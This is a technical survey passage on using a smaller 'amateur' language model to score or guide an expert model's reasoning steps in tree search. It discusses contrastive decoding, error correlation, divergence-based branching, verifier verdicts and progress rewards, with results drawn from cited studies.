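In the example above, $ad$ is 0.026 and $bc$ is 0.058, so the condition fails. It holds if $a = 0.30$, $b = 0.02$, $c = 0.50$ and $d = 0.18$. The expert is still right 80% of the time, but it is now right in 94% of disagreements and 74% of agreements.

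The same condition can be written as

$$\frac{d}{b+d} > \frac{c}{a+c}$$

The left side is the share of the expert's mistakes that the amateur repeats, and the right side is the share of the expert's correct choices that the amateur also makes. Rewarding disagreement therefore works only if the amateur repeats a larger share of the expert's mistakes than of its correct choices. In the second example, the shares are 90% and 63%. Contrastive decoding similarly assumes that the two models share faults, which is plausible for repetitive prose but has to be measured for reasoning steps.

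If there are two options and the models' errors are independent, an amateur with accuracy $m$ repeats a fraction $1-m$ of the expert's mistakes and matches a fraction $m$ of its correct answers. The condition then holds only if $m$ is below 0.5, meaning the amateur does worse than chance.

Correlated errors make it easier to satisfy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim. With error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the errors, it is

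$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When there are only two options, two wrong models must make the same error, so the formula also gives $d$. With an expert at 80% accuracy and an amateur at 60%, $ad$ exceeds $bc$ once the correlation passes 0.27. With an amateur at 70%, the threshold rises to 0.58. An amateur nearly as good as the expert matches so many of its correct choices that disagreement is more likely to be a warning.

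### How often language models share errors

The measured correlations are close to the lower of those thresholds. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models, from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge whether claims were true. Errors in the models' written verdicts had an average correlation of 0.25. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families.

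If those figures carried over to an expert with 80% accuracy and an amateur with 60%, a correlation of 0.36 would make the expert right in 83% of disagreements and 79% of agreements. At 0.26, both would be about 80%, so disagreement would be almost no evidence of whether the expert was right. The comparison is rough, because Gorbett and colleagues computed the correlations only on false claims, which were not reasoning steps. Still, it suggests that whether disagreement should raise or lower a step's score can depend on the pair of models.

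Rewarding disagreement also works best when there are only two options. If there are many ways to be wrong, two models can make different mistakes, which moves cases from $d$ to $b$. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on four-option questions, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. For 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, it was 42%, against 13%.

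These averages cap the left side of the condition. Even if the amateur failed every question the expert got wrong, it would repeat only 60% of the expert's mistakes in the first set and 42% in the second. Rewarding disagreement would then make sense only if the amateur solved fewer than 60% of the questions the expert solved in the first set, or fewer than 42% in the second.

When two related Llama models, with 70 and 90 billion parameters, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, far above the average. Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had none of these in common. An expert and amateur from one family, like the Llama 3 models in SC-MCTS*, are therefore more likely than most pairs to share mistakes,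 although their difference in size should reduce the overlap.

More recent work also finds that models from different developers share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15, 10 of 14 and 6 of 12 cases, compared with about a third expected by chance. The 6 of 12 result could be due to chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

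Gorbett and Jana's results allow a more direct check of the sign. They also tested a yes-or-no signal: whether the verifier, solving the problem itself, reaches the same final answer as the generator. With the generator in the expert's place, the AUROC of this signal is above 0.5 exactly when $bc$ exceeds $ad$. It was above 0.5 in all 54 combinations of models and benchmark that they list, so in each combination the generator's answers were more likely to be wrong when the verifier disagreed.

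The verifiers in those tests were the stronger models, but agreement is symmetric, so the same figures also constrain how often a larger model is right when a smaller one agrees or disagrees with it. On GSM8K, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved 37% of the problems and an 8-billion-parameter one solved 61%. The AUROC for detecting the smaller model's errors was 0.875. If two correct answers always count as a match, these numbers imply that the larger model was right on at least roughly 70% of the problems where the two agreed and about half of those where they disagreed.

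That is the pairing a contrast score would use, and it favours agreement. However, an arithmetic problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models rarely give the same one. A Blocksworld state has only a few legal moves, so shared mistakes are more likely and it is harder to predict whether disagreement should raise or lower the score. Someone with a set of solved problems can count the four groups for their own pair of models before choosing.

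### Rewarding divergence during training

One recent training method for reasoning tasks rewards a model for diverging from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution, rather than from a smaller model. Ordinary self-distillation trains the model to match that copy. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, found that on mathematics this matching discouraged words such as "Wait" and "Maybe", which a model uses when it reconsiders its approach. The copy doesn't need these words because it already has the solution.

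They reversed the sign, so that training increases the JSD between the model and its informed copy. With this change, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.6% for ordinary self-distillation and 57.4% for reinforcement learning alone. Across five models, the gain over reinforcement learning alone ranged from 2.1 to 11.5 points.

This is weak evidence for rewarding divergence from an amateur model. The copy misleads because it knows the answer, while an amateur misleads because it is less capable, so they make different errors. In both cases, whether disagreement should raise or lower a step's score depends on the kind of errors the second model makes.

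The formula may be more useful to a search than the result. Although the method increases a JSD, the reward for each token has a direction. With the expert in the place of the model and the amateur in the place of its copy, the reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2p_e}{p_e + p_a}$$

In the three-token example, the formula gives +0.17 for A, −0.29 for B and 0 for C, the same order as the log-ratio. Its maximum is ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, so the earlier outlier that added 13.1 to a sum of log-ratios would add at most that much. Shen and colleagues use the formula for training, so how well it works as a search score is unknown, but it has the upper bound that Gao and colleagues wanted from the JSD and can still give sibling steps different scores.

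### Using divergence to decide where to branch

A search can also use divergence to decide where to try alternatives, then use another reward to choose between them. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes one such method, belief-shift branching, for training reasoning models. It compares one model's expected answer at successive points in a solution, without an amateur model.

The training program samples four solutions to a problem and picks one point in each, from which the model writes two new continuations. A checker then scores all 12 answers. If continuations from the same point end differently, the step after that point matters. If the answer was already settled by then, they all end the same way and the model learns nothing from them.

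To choose where to branch, the program checks up to 16 line breaks in each solution. At each one, it adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and records the model's probabilities for the next token. It then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions at neighbouring line breaks and branches just before the step with the largest change. On mathematics, this takes about 1% of the compute of a training step.

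Before any training, the researchers checked whether the chosen points were where the chance of success changed. They estimated that chance by sampling 16 completions from each of up to 128 points in a solution. Across four models and two benchmarks, a belief-shift measure located the changes best in all eight combinations. Token entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks without looking at the content. In one solution, ten branch points chosen by the JSD captured 3.6 times as much change as ten chosen by entropy, because six of the entropy points fell where success was already certain.

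In training, belief-shift branching gave the best average mathematics score for all three models tested, beating the best alternative by 2.6 points for OLMo-3-7B, 4.2 for Nemotron-9B and 0.9 for Qwen3-4B. On programming problems it scored highest for two of the three, but for Nemotron-9B, branching at the midpoint scored 64.5% against 64.0% for belief-shift branching. The gains were small for Qwen3-4B because its continuations reached the same answer 63% of the time, even though the method identified the better places to branch.

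A misleading JSD does less harm here than in a step score. It wastes a branch but doesn't reward a bad step, because the checker determines which continuation gets credit. Ding found a similar difference between using agreement to judge whether an answer is correct and using it to decide when to stop sampling. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on graduate-level science questions, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. But a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples on average with no increase in errors.

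*R2R* (2025) applies the idea to two models of different sizes. The small model writes most of the solution, and the large one replaces only the tokens at which their reasoning would diverge. This raised the small model's performance 4.6-fold while using the large model for less than 15% of the work. The result suggests that the important differences between the models occur at only a few tokens.

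A tree search could use the JSD between expert and amateur in the same way, for example by sampling six candidate steps where it is high and two where it is low. The JSD can't rank sibling steps, but that would no longer matter because the program would only use it to decide how many to sample. The main risk is that the models may differ over wording and not over the move. "Pick up the red block" and "lift the red block" lead to the same state, but a high JSD at the first word would still make the program take extra samples there. The program could avoid most of this by asking both models for their next action in a fixed format and comparing the answers.

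## Using the smaller model's verdicts and completions

Wording can distort a likelihood score as well as the JSD, because the amateur may assign a low probability to a step it would take itself but phrase differently. Gorbett and Jana note this weakness in their own perplexity signal. A search program can reduce the problem by having the amateur judge the step, or continue the solution from it, and comparing the results.

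### Asking both models for a verdict

The program shows each model the problem, the steps so far and the proposed step, and asks whether the step is correct. It then reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, so neither model has to write anything. If $y_e$ and $y_a$ are the expert's and the amateur's probabilities of "Yes", rescaled so that "Yes" and "No" add up to 1, one possible contrast is the difference in log-odds:

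$$D = \ln\frac{y_e}{1-y_e} - \ln\frac{y_a}{1-y_a}$$

In the three-block puzzle, suppose the expert assigns values of 0.80 to "pick up red" and 0.60 to "pick up orange", and the amateur assigns 0.55 and 0.70. $D$ is then +1.19 for red and −0.44 for orange. A program that rewards agreement would add the two log-odds instead, which gives 1.59 for red and 1.25 for orange.

Unlike the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this score can rank sibling steps and doesn't require the models to share a vocabulary. If a model approves steps too readily, the ranking doesn't change as long as this bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of every step, because it cancels out when the program compares siblings.

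The main doubt is whether the verdicts contain enough information. Gorbett and Jana tested eight pairs of models on GSM8K, asking the verifier in each pair whether the generator's answer was correct. The verdicts had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while the verifier's perplexity on the same solutions scored 0.66. In their larger comparison, with 15 pairs, the gap was much smaller (0.60 against 0.62), but it widened to 0.58 against 0.66 when the very weak 270-million-parameter generator was left out.

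When Llama-3-8B judged the answers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC was 0.42 in one test and 0.69 in the other, so yes-or-no prompting seems sensitive to details of the set-up. On multiple-choice and trivia questions, verdicts averaged between 0.51 and 0.53, while perplexity reached 0.68 to 0.76.

Small models' verdicts on their own steps have also helped tree search little. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, tested RAP, which asks the model whether each new sub-question is useful. When they replaced the model's verdict with a random number, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 24.3% to 22.9% for LLaMA2-7B and from 56.3% to 55.5% for Mistral-7B. Adding self-evaluation to their own search lowered LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 74.4% to 70.3%. SC-MCTS* also includes a self-evaluation reward, but a larger model may give better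 verdicts.

### Whether a weak solver can be a good judge

*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with higher scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, were also better at evaluating solutions. The correlation was 0.83 across eight Llama and Qwen models. To measure evaluation skill, the researchers gave each model ten solutions to a problem, only one of them correct, and selected the one whose final answer had the highest probability under the model.

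That correlation is for confidence in the final answer, which worked better than verdicts. With the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, confidence selected the correct solution 27.1% of the time, compared with 16.6% for yes-or-no prompting and 10% expected from random choice. A small amateur that solves few problems is therefore likely to be a poor evaluator, and asking it for a verdict may leave some of its knowledge unused.

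Perplexity over the whole solution did worst in that test, at 2.1%, which seems to contradict Gorbett and Jana. But the ten solutions came from a pool of 14 models, so perplexity may have reflected how familiar each writing style was. Gorbett and Jana compared one generator's answers to different problems. Neither test reproduces the comparison made in a search, which is between steps that one expert wrote for one problem.

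Models that solve problems about equally well can differ in how well they judge solutions. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) asked three small models whether complete solutions by larger reasoning models were correct. Some wrong solutions contained natural errors. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro had inserted a mistake and carried it through to the answer. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong solutions rejected and the share of right ones approved. Chance is 0.5. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

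| Judge | MATH problems solved alone | MATH, inserted errors | MATH, natural errors | GPQA, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 21% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Phi-3-Mini's verdicts were useful on mathematics problems that it could rarely solve, while the Llama model's were no better than chance. None of the models could judge answers to the science questions, perhaps because a model can recheck arithmetic but can't work out a fact it never learned. A smaller model's solve rate may be a misleading guide to the quality of its verdicts, so it is better to test the verdicts on problems with known answers from the intended task.

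A stronger expert's errors are harder for the judge to detect. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models often contain contradictions, while those from strong models tend to follow consistently from an early mistake and so look sound.

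*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more encouraging results for single steps. Three frontier models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. Approving every step would only have made the two shares equal, so the models did detect some of their errors. But each judge was as capable as the generator, whereas a smaller model would be less capable.

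### Checking whether a second model reaches the same answer

Instead of asking for an opinion, a program can give the second model part of a solution and see where it ends up. Qi and colleagues do this in a system called rStar. The procedure has four stages:

1. A small model runs 32 iterations of tree search on a problem, and the program keeps every complete solution.
2. For each solution, the program picks a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through and shows a second model only the steps before it.
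3. The second model writes the rest. If it reaches the same answer, the solution stays in.
4. Among the remaining solutions, the program picks the one with the highest product of its search reward and the confidence in its final answer.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with Phi-3-Mini as the second model. The middle column is for the same search with the answer chosen by majority vote, so comparing it with the last column shows what the second model adds.

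| Model running the search | Single chain | Search and majority vote | Search and second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.5% | 27.2% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.5% | 64.6% | 81.9% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 47.2% | 74.4% | 85.5% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 74.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |

The models are of similar size, from 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well a small model can check a large one. Phi-3-Mini was also the stronger model at math in every row. It solved 83.5% of the problems with a single chain, more than LLaMA2-7B solved with the full system, so some of the gain probably came from the second model's own ability.

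StrategyQA gives a better idea of what a weaker checker adds. Phi-3-Mini answered 63.6% of its questions correctly with a single reasoning chain, slightly less than three of the models it was checking. With Phi-3-Mini as the checker, those models' accuracy was 2.2, 0.9 and 0.1 percentage points higher than with majority vote.

The second model also has to be different from the first. When LLaMA3-8B-Instruct checked its own GSM8K solutions, accuracy was 88.8%, almost the same as with a majority vote. Using GPT-4 as the checker raised accuracy to 92.6%, only 1.5 points higher than with Phi-3-Mini.

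A checker's mistakes can eliminate good solutions. In one of the rStar examples, the problem gives $a+b=8$, $b+c=-3$ and $a+c=-5$ and asks for $abc$. The first model correctly gets −120. In one continuation, the second model finds $b=5$ but miscalculates $c$ and gets −30, so it disagrees with a correct solution. A much weaker amateur would often disagree with correct solutions in this way. A second model may also confirm a wrong answer by following a flawed opening to the same result.

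rStar applies the check to complete solutions after the search. To turn it into a step score, a program could have the amateur complete the solution several times from just after the step, and count how often it reaches the expert's answer. Blocksworld would need a different comparison, since every successful plan ends with the same goal met. There, the program could count how often the amateur's plan reaches the goal.

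### Measuring progress with a weaker solver

The amateur's success rate after a step also depends on how promising the position was before it. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore score the change. They call the model that completes the solutions the prover, and define the progress made by step $a$ from state $s$ as

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the prover's chance of solving the problem before the step and $Q(s,a)$ is its chance after the step.

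Suppose a good step raises a weak solver's chance of finding the answer from 20% to 50%, for a progress score of 0.30. The same step might raise a strong solver's chance from 95% to 97%, for a score of only 0.02, because that solver would probably have found the answer anyway. The smaller change is also much harder to measure. If estimating the first change to a given relative precision takes 16 completions before the step and 16 after it, estimating the second equally well takes about 670 at each point.

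A solver that is too weak has the opposite problem. It almost never succeeds, so its chance of success stays near zero after good and bad steps alike. Setlur and colleagues derive two conditions for a useful prover. Its progress scores must vary enough across the steps that the base model (the one being improved, here the expert) proposes. The scores also must not conflict too strongly with the base model's chances of success, or the prover will reward steps that the base model can't use.

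The prover should also differ from the base model, because in reinforcement learning, adding the base model's own progress to its outcome reward gives exactly the same update as the outcome reward alone. A different prover can still use the same network. For example, best-of-$K$ samples $K$ solutions from the base model and keeps the best. With a perfect checker, it succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$, where $q$ is the base model's chance of success with a single sample.

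Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of solving the problem after one step and a 30% chance after another. The gap is 20 percentage points for a single attempt and 42 for best-of-4 (34% against 76%), but only 3 for best-of-32, which nearly always succeeds after either step. In a search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH, best-of-4 was a better prover than best-of-2 or best-of-32.

The search ranks steps by the base model's chance of success plus a weighted progress term:

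$$Q_{\text{base}}(s,a) + \alpha A_{\text{prover}}(s,a)$$

The first term alone can favour a poor step from a good position. In one example, a search using only that term keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20 from a less promising state. Adding the progress term corrects this. With a 9-billion-parameter model, a search using both terms was about eight times as compute-efficient as one using only the first. Across three model sizes, the search with both terms was also at least 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and choosing one with a trained outcome model.

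The closest test to pairing an expert with an amateur used Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters as provers for one another. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter one. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter prover was best for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. These results support using a smaller model, though the size gaps were much smaller than the gap between 70 billion and 1 billion parameters.

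They also rely on training. Setlur and colleagues sampled completions for problems with known answers, then trained models to predict both terms of the reward. A search without a trained model would have to sample completions as it goes and determine which ones succeed. In Blocksworld, a program can check whether a plan reaches the goal, but an open mathematics problem has no such check.

### Whether the small model can follow the large one's steps

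Judging a step by the progress a weak solver makes with it is fair only if the solver can use a good step. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with about 84,000 solutions from 12 reasoning models. They gave Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B increasingly long openings of correct solutions and had them finish each solution. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across all opening lengths.

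The most accurate reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but came 11th of 12 in transfer utility. Across all the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate and ranked first and third in transfer utility. Both write long solutions, and length was associated with higher transfer utility, but controlling for length barely changed the link between accuracy and transfer utility.

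A step score could reward explanation over correctness. Suppose a terse but correct step raises the expert's chance of success from 60% to 90%. If the amateur can't build on the step, its chance may stay at 10%, and the step gets a progress score of zero. A longer, less useful step might score higher because the amateur can build on it. Asking the expert to write out intermediate results could help, but would make every step longer.

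Verdicts may have the same problem. On MATH, the reasoning models with higher transfer utility also wrote solutions that Phi-3-Mini judged more accurately. For natural errors, its F1 score (which combines the share of errors it caught with the share of its warnings that were right) was 0.80 on Kimi-K2's solutions and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. This relationship did not hold on GPQA. Following a step should be easier in Blocksworld, because the program can describe the position of every block after each move, but the amateur still has to plan the remaining moves.

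### One forward pass or many completions

Computing a log-ratio or a verdict takes one forward pass per model for each step, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing step in parallel. A completion takes more passes because the model has to generate it one token at a time.

The earlier example had three candidates at each of six steps. If each candidate has 10 tokens and the program stores the computation for the shared text, the amateur processes 180 new tokens to compute all 18 log-ratios. Adding a 30-token question after each candidate to get verdicts raises this to 720 tokens. If the amateur instead writes eight 200-token completions per candidate, it generates 28,800 tokens. Progress scores need eight more completions from the starting position, but the program can reuse the rest from one step to the next.

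If compute per token is proportional to model size, generating 28,800 tokens with a 1-billion-parameter amateur takes as much compute as generating about 410 with a 70-billion-parameter expert. That is a little over twice the compute used to generate the 180 tokens in the candidates, and with an 8-billion-parameter amateur it would be 18 times. A tiny model therefore keeps the compute for completions manageable, but it is also the most likely to fail from every position.

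Full systems can require much more computation. With LLaMA2-7B, rStar averaged 167 model calls and 367,000 generated tokens per GSM8K question, mostly for the search. Running the whole test set took about four and a half days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

The extra compute can improve the signal considerably. On GSM8K, the answer-agreement signal that Gorbett and Jana tested had an average AUROC of 0.90, far above perplexity's. A verifier weaker than the generator would probably add less. Gorbett and Jana suggest using the single pass to decide which answers need a check that takes more compute. A tree search could do the same by scoring every candidate with a log-ratio and sampling completions only when the top two scores are close.

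## Choosing the smaller model

A tiny model adds little compute, but the contrast helps only if the larger model differs from it mainly where the larger model is right. That depends on how much weaker the smaller model is and how similarly the two were trained. The evidence on both points comes from methods that choose single tokens or train a model, so it applies only indirectly to tree search.

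### Contrast on reasoning tasks in 2023

O'Brien and Lewis used four of Meta's first-generation LLaMA models as experts and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur with the same architecture and training data. None of the models had instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. The contrast changed which token the expert generated next, without a tree search or scores for whole steps.

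The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems, at different weights $\beta$ on the contrast.

| Expert | No contrast | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.7% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.0% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.2% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 51.0% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 44.6% |

The largest gain was about 8 points, for the 30-billion-parameter expert. Contrast also helped with voting, raising LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 68.0% to 74.0% when the final answer was the most common one among 20 solutions sampled per problem. These models are old, however. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.5% on GSM8K for an 8-billion-parameter model after ordinary fine-tuning, so the 2023 gains are weak evidence of how much contrast would help current experts.

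On other tasks, contrast either didn't help or lowered accuracy. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell slightly for three of the four experts. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that contrast amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur, so it can't help with problems far beyond the expert's ability. Contrast also gave no consistent gain on GSM8K when the prompt contained no worked reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, all four experts did worse, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Factual recall also got worse, with LLaMA-65B dropping from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA.

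In a manual review of errors on 100 GSM8K problems, contrast reduced solutions with a missing step from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings of the problem from 24 to 21, but arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8. Differences this small could easily be chance. A separate test supports the rise in arithmetic errors, since contrast lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy on standalone multiplications and subtractions from 58.4% to 57.6%.

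The evidence on copying is stronger because it comes from 26,000 sampled solutions. With contrast, the solutions repeated less of the question's wording, and accuracy rose from 44.6% to 51.1% at almost the same length. This could matter in Blocksworld, where a model may stack orange on red too early just because the goal in the prompt includes "orange on red". If the amateur gives that move a higher probability than the expert does, a log-ratio score would count against it.

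### How much weaker the amateur should be

For LLaMA-65B, the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur raised GSM8K accuracy from 51.0% to 56.8%, but a fully trained 7-billion-parameter amateur lowered it to 49.9%. Li and colleagues had also found that a larger size gap worked better for open-ended writing. The amateur needed to be less capable, which could be achieved through less training as well as smaller size. When O'Brien and Lewis took the same 7-billion-parameter model from 10% and 23% of the way through its training, accuracy was 57.0% and 56.8%.

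Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LightReasoner*, varied the capability gap more systematically. Their method uses the contrast to train the expert, so the amateur is not needed afterwards:

1. The expert begins solutions to 1,000 GSM8K training problems and stops each one after 128 tokens.
2. At every token, the program computes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_v p_e(v)\ln\frac{p_e(v)}{p_a(v)}$, which is the log-ratio that the expert's own choices would have on average. It keeps the positions where this exceeds 0.4, about a fifth of the total.
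3. At each of those positions, it applies the plausibility constraint and turns the remaining log-ratios into a target distribution with softmax.
4. The expert trains to match the targets.

The three-token example from earlier has a divergence of 0.35, so it would just miss the cutoff.

The contrastive method, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the expert and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the amateur, raised the expert's average over seven benchmarks from 42.4% to 54.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's own correct solutions reached 50.1%. The contrastive method took half an hour on one graphics processor instead of four hours, trained on about 20,000 tokens instead of 1.77 million, and needed no answer key. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the two methods nearly tied at 54.7% and 54.5%, but the contrastive method took 45 minutes and ordinary fine-tuning took nine and a half hours.

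An ablation with the smaller expert tested the size and direction of the divergence separately. Removing the KL filter lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks only from 54.0% to 53.8%, but removing the log-ratio targets lowered it to 44.8%. Almost all the gain in accuracy therefore came from identifying the tokens to which the expert assigned a higher probability than the amateur did. The JSD reward in SC-MCTS* does not include this information.

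Wang and colleagues then kept the expert fixed and changed the amateur. The last two columns give the expert's average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Expert | Amateur | Expert's lead on GSM8K (points) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 38.2 | 52.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1 | 52.7% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | −42.3 | 52.7% | 53.2% |
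| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 53.2 | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.1 | 63.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | −27.3 | 63.9% | 63.3% |

Contrasting the two models helped whenever the stronger one led the weaker by 35 points or more, even if they were the same size, but hurt when the lead was 15 points. No pair had a lead between 15 and 35 points, so the threshold is unknown, and it may well differ for other models.

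The leads are also hard to interpret. The two general-purpose amateurs solved only about 4% and 7% of the GSM8K problems, so part of the gap may come from answers that weren't in the expected format. The amateur with the 15-point lead was also the only weaker one with special math training. It may have done badly because it had learned the same skills as the expert, leaving little useful difference between them.

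Wang and colleagues also warn that the two models can diverge strongly even when both are following a wrong line of reasoning, in which case the method would reinforce an error. They reduce this risk by using easy problems and only the first 128 tokens. A tree search can't rely on either restriction, because people use it for hard problems and it has to score late steps as well as early ones.

### Why the contrast helps and when it overshoots

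Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, interpret the contrast as a guess at what a much larger model would predict. The weighted version of contrastive decoding can be rewritten as

$$s(v) = z_e(v) + \beta\,[z_e(v) - z_a(v)]$$

It starts from the expert's logit and adds a fraction $\beta$ of the change between the amateur and the expert. Suppose a token's logit changes in a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases. Then $s(v)$ is exactly the logit of a hypothetical model with

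$$S_h = S_e\left(\frac{S_e}{S_a}\right)^{\beta}$$

parameters, where $S_e$ and $S_a$ are the sizes of the expert and the amateur. Chang and colleagues prove this for the version of the method that gives the amateur a temperature, and the formula above is their result expressed with $\beta$.

For LLaMA-65B and the 1.5-billion-parameter amateur, $\beta = 0.5$ corresponds to a model with about 430 billion parameters, and $\beta = 1$ to one with 2.8 trillion. The drop in accuracy to 44.6% at $\beta = 1$ is consistent with such a long extrapolation. The plain log-ratio corresponds to letting $\beta$ grow without limit, so it matches no finite model size. This is another reason to add the expert's own log-probability to a log-ratio score during search.

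The LLaMA results also allow a rough check of the theory. With the 30-billion-parameter expert and $\beta = 0.25$, the hypothetical model has about 63 billion parameters, almost the size of LLaMA-65B. The expert scored 35.2% alone and 40.0% with the contrast, while LLaMA-65B scored 51.0%. Linear extrapolation from the two smaller models therefore improved the score, but it closed only about 30% of the gap to the larger model.

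The same picture explains why a big size gap tends to help. Two widely spaced points give a better idea of the trend than two close together, and a tiny amateur is less likely to know the easy answers already. When it does know them, the extrapolation can go wrong in a way that Chang and colleagues call "obvious blindness". In their example, clues about a flying animal point to "bees". Both models know this, but only the expert also considers "invertebrates". Suppose the logits are:

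| Answer | Amateur | Expert | Contrast with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Invertebrates | 1 | 7 | 10 |

"Invertebrates" scores higher than "bees" because its logit rose more between the two models, although the expert gives "bees" a higher probability. The plausibility constraint doesn't rule out "invertebrates" because the expert gives it about 14% of the probability of "bees", which is above the usual 10% cutoff.

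They found signs of this problem on a set of science questions, using Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters. Contrast reduced perplexity on the correct answer (lower is better) from the expert's 8.13 to 7.74. When they made the questions easier by adding the relevant facts to the prompt, contrast reduced it only from 5.70 to 5.69.

Their own method replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off, fitted to the probabilities from several model sizes. They then fine-tune the amateur so that the usual subtraction gives the curve's end point. This reduced perplexity to 5.02 on the easier questions but made no real difference on the harder ones (7.77). The straight line seems to fail mainly on questions where the amateur already does well.

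In a tree search, many correct moves are obvious in this sense. If the only sensible move is to put down a block, both models may rate it highly, and a log-ratio score then gives it almost no credit. A smaller $\beta$ reduces this problem by shortening the extrapolation. An amateur that performs poorly on the task also helps, provided that it still produces coherent text.

### Shared training data and post-training

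If the two models learned from different text, the contrast measures that difference as well as the difference in ability. Chang and colleagues describe a smaller model that mentions Biden more often than Trump because of its training data. Subtracting its scores pushes the larger model towards Trump, even where Biden is the right answer. This is less likely when both models come from the same family. Related models are also more likely to make the same mistakes, which helps when the score rewards disagreement.

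Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, can create the same kind of mismatch. A tuned expert may often write "Let me check that this block is clear", while an untuned amateur assigns that sentence a low probability. A step containing the sentence then gets a high log-ratio whether or not the move is good. The simplest precaution is to compare an instruction-tuned expert with an instruction-tuned amateur.

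There is little direct evidence on how much a mismatch in tuning matters. When Wang and colleagues paired instruction-tuned experts with an untuned amateur, the average score rose from 67.7% to 67.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter expert and fell from 73.2% to 72.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. But these experts were already strong on the benchmarks, and ordinary fine-tuning barely helped them either, so the mismatch may not explain the lack of improvement. O'Brien and Lewis also leave open whether their results extend to tuned models.

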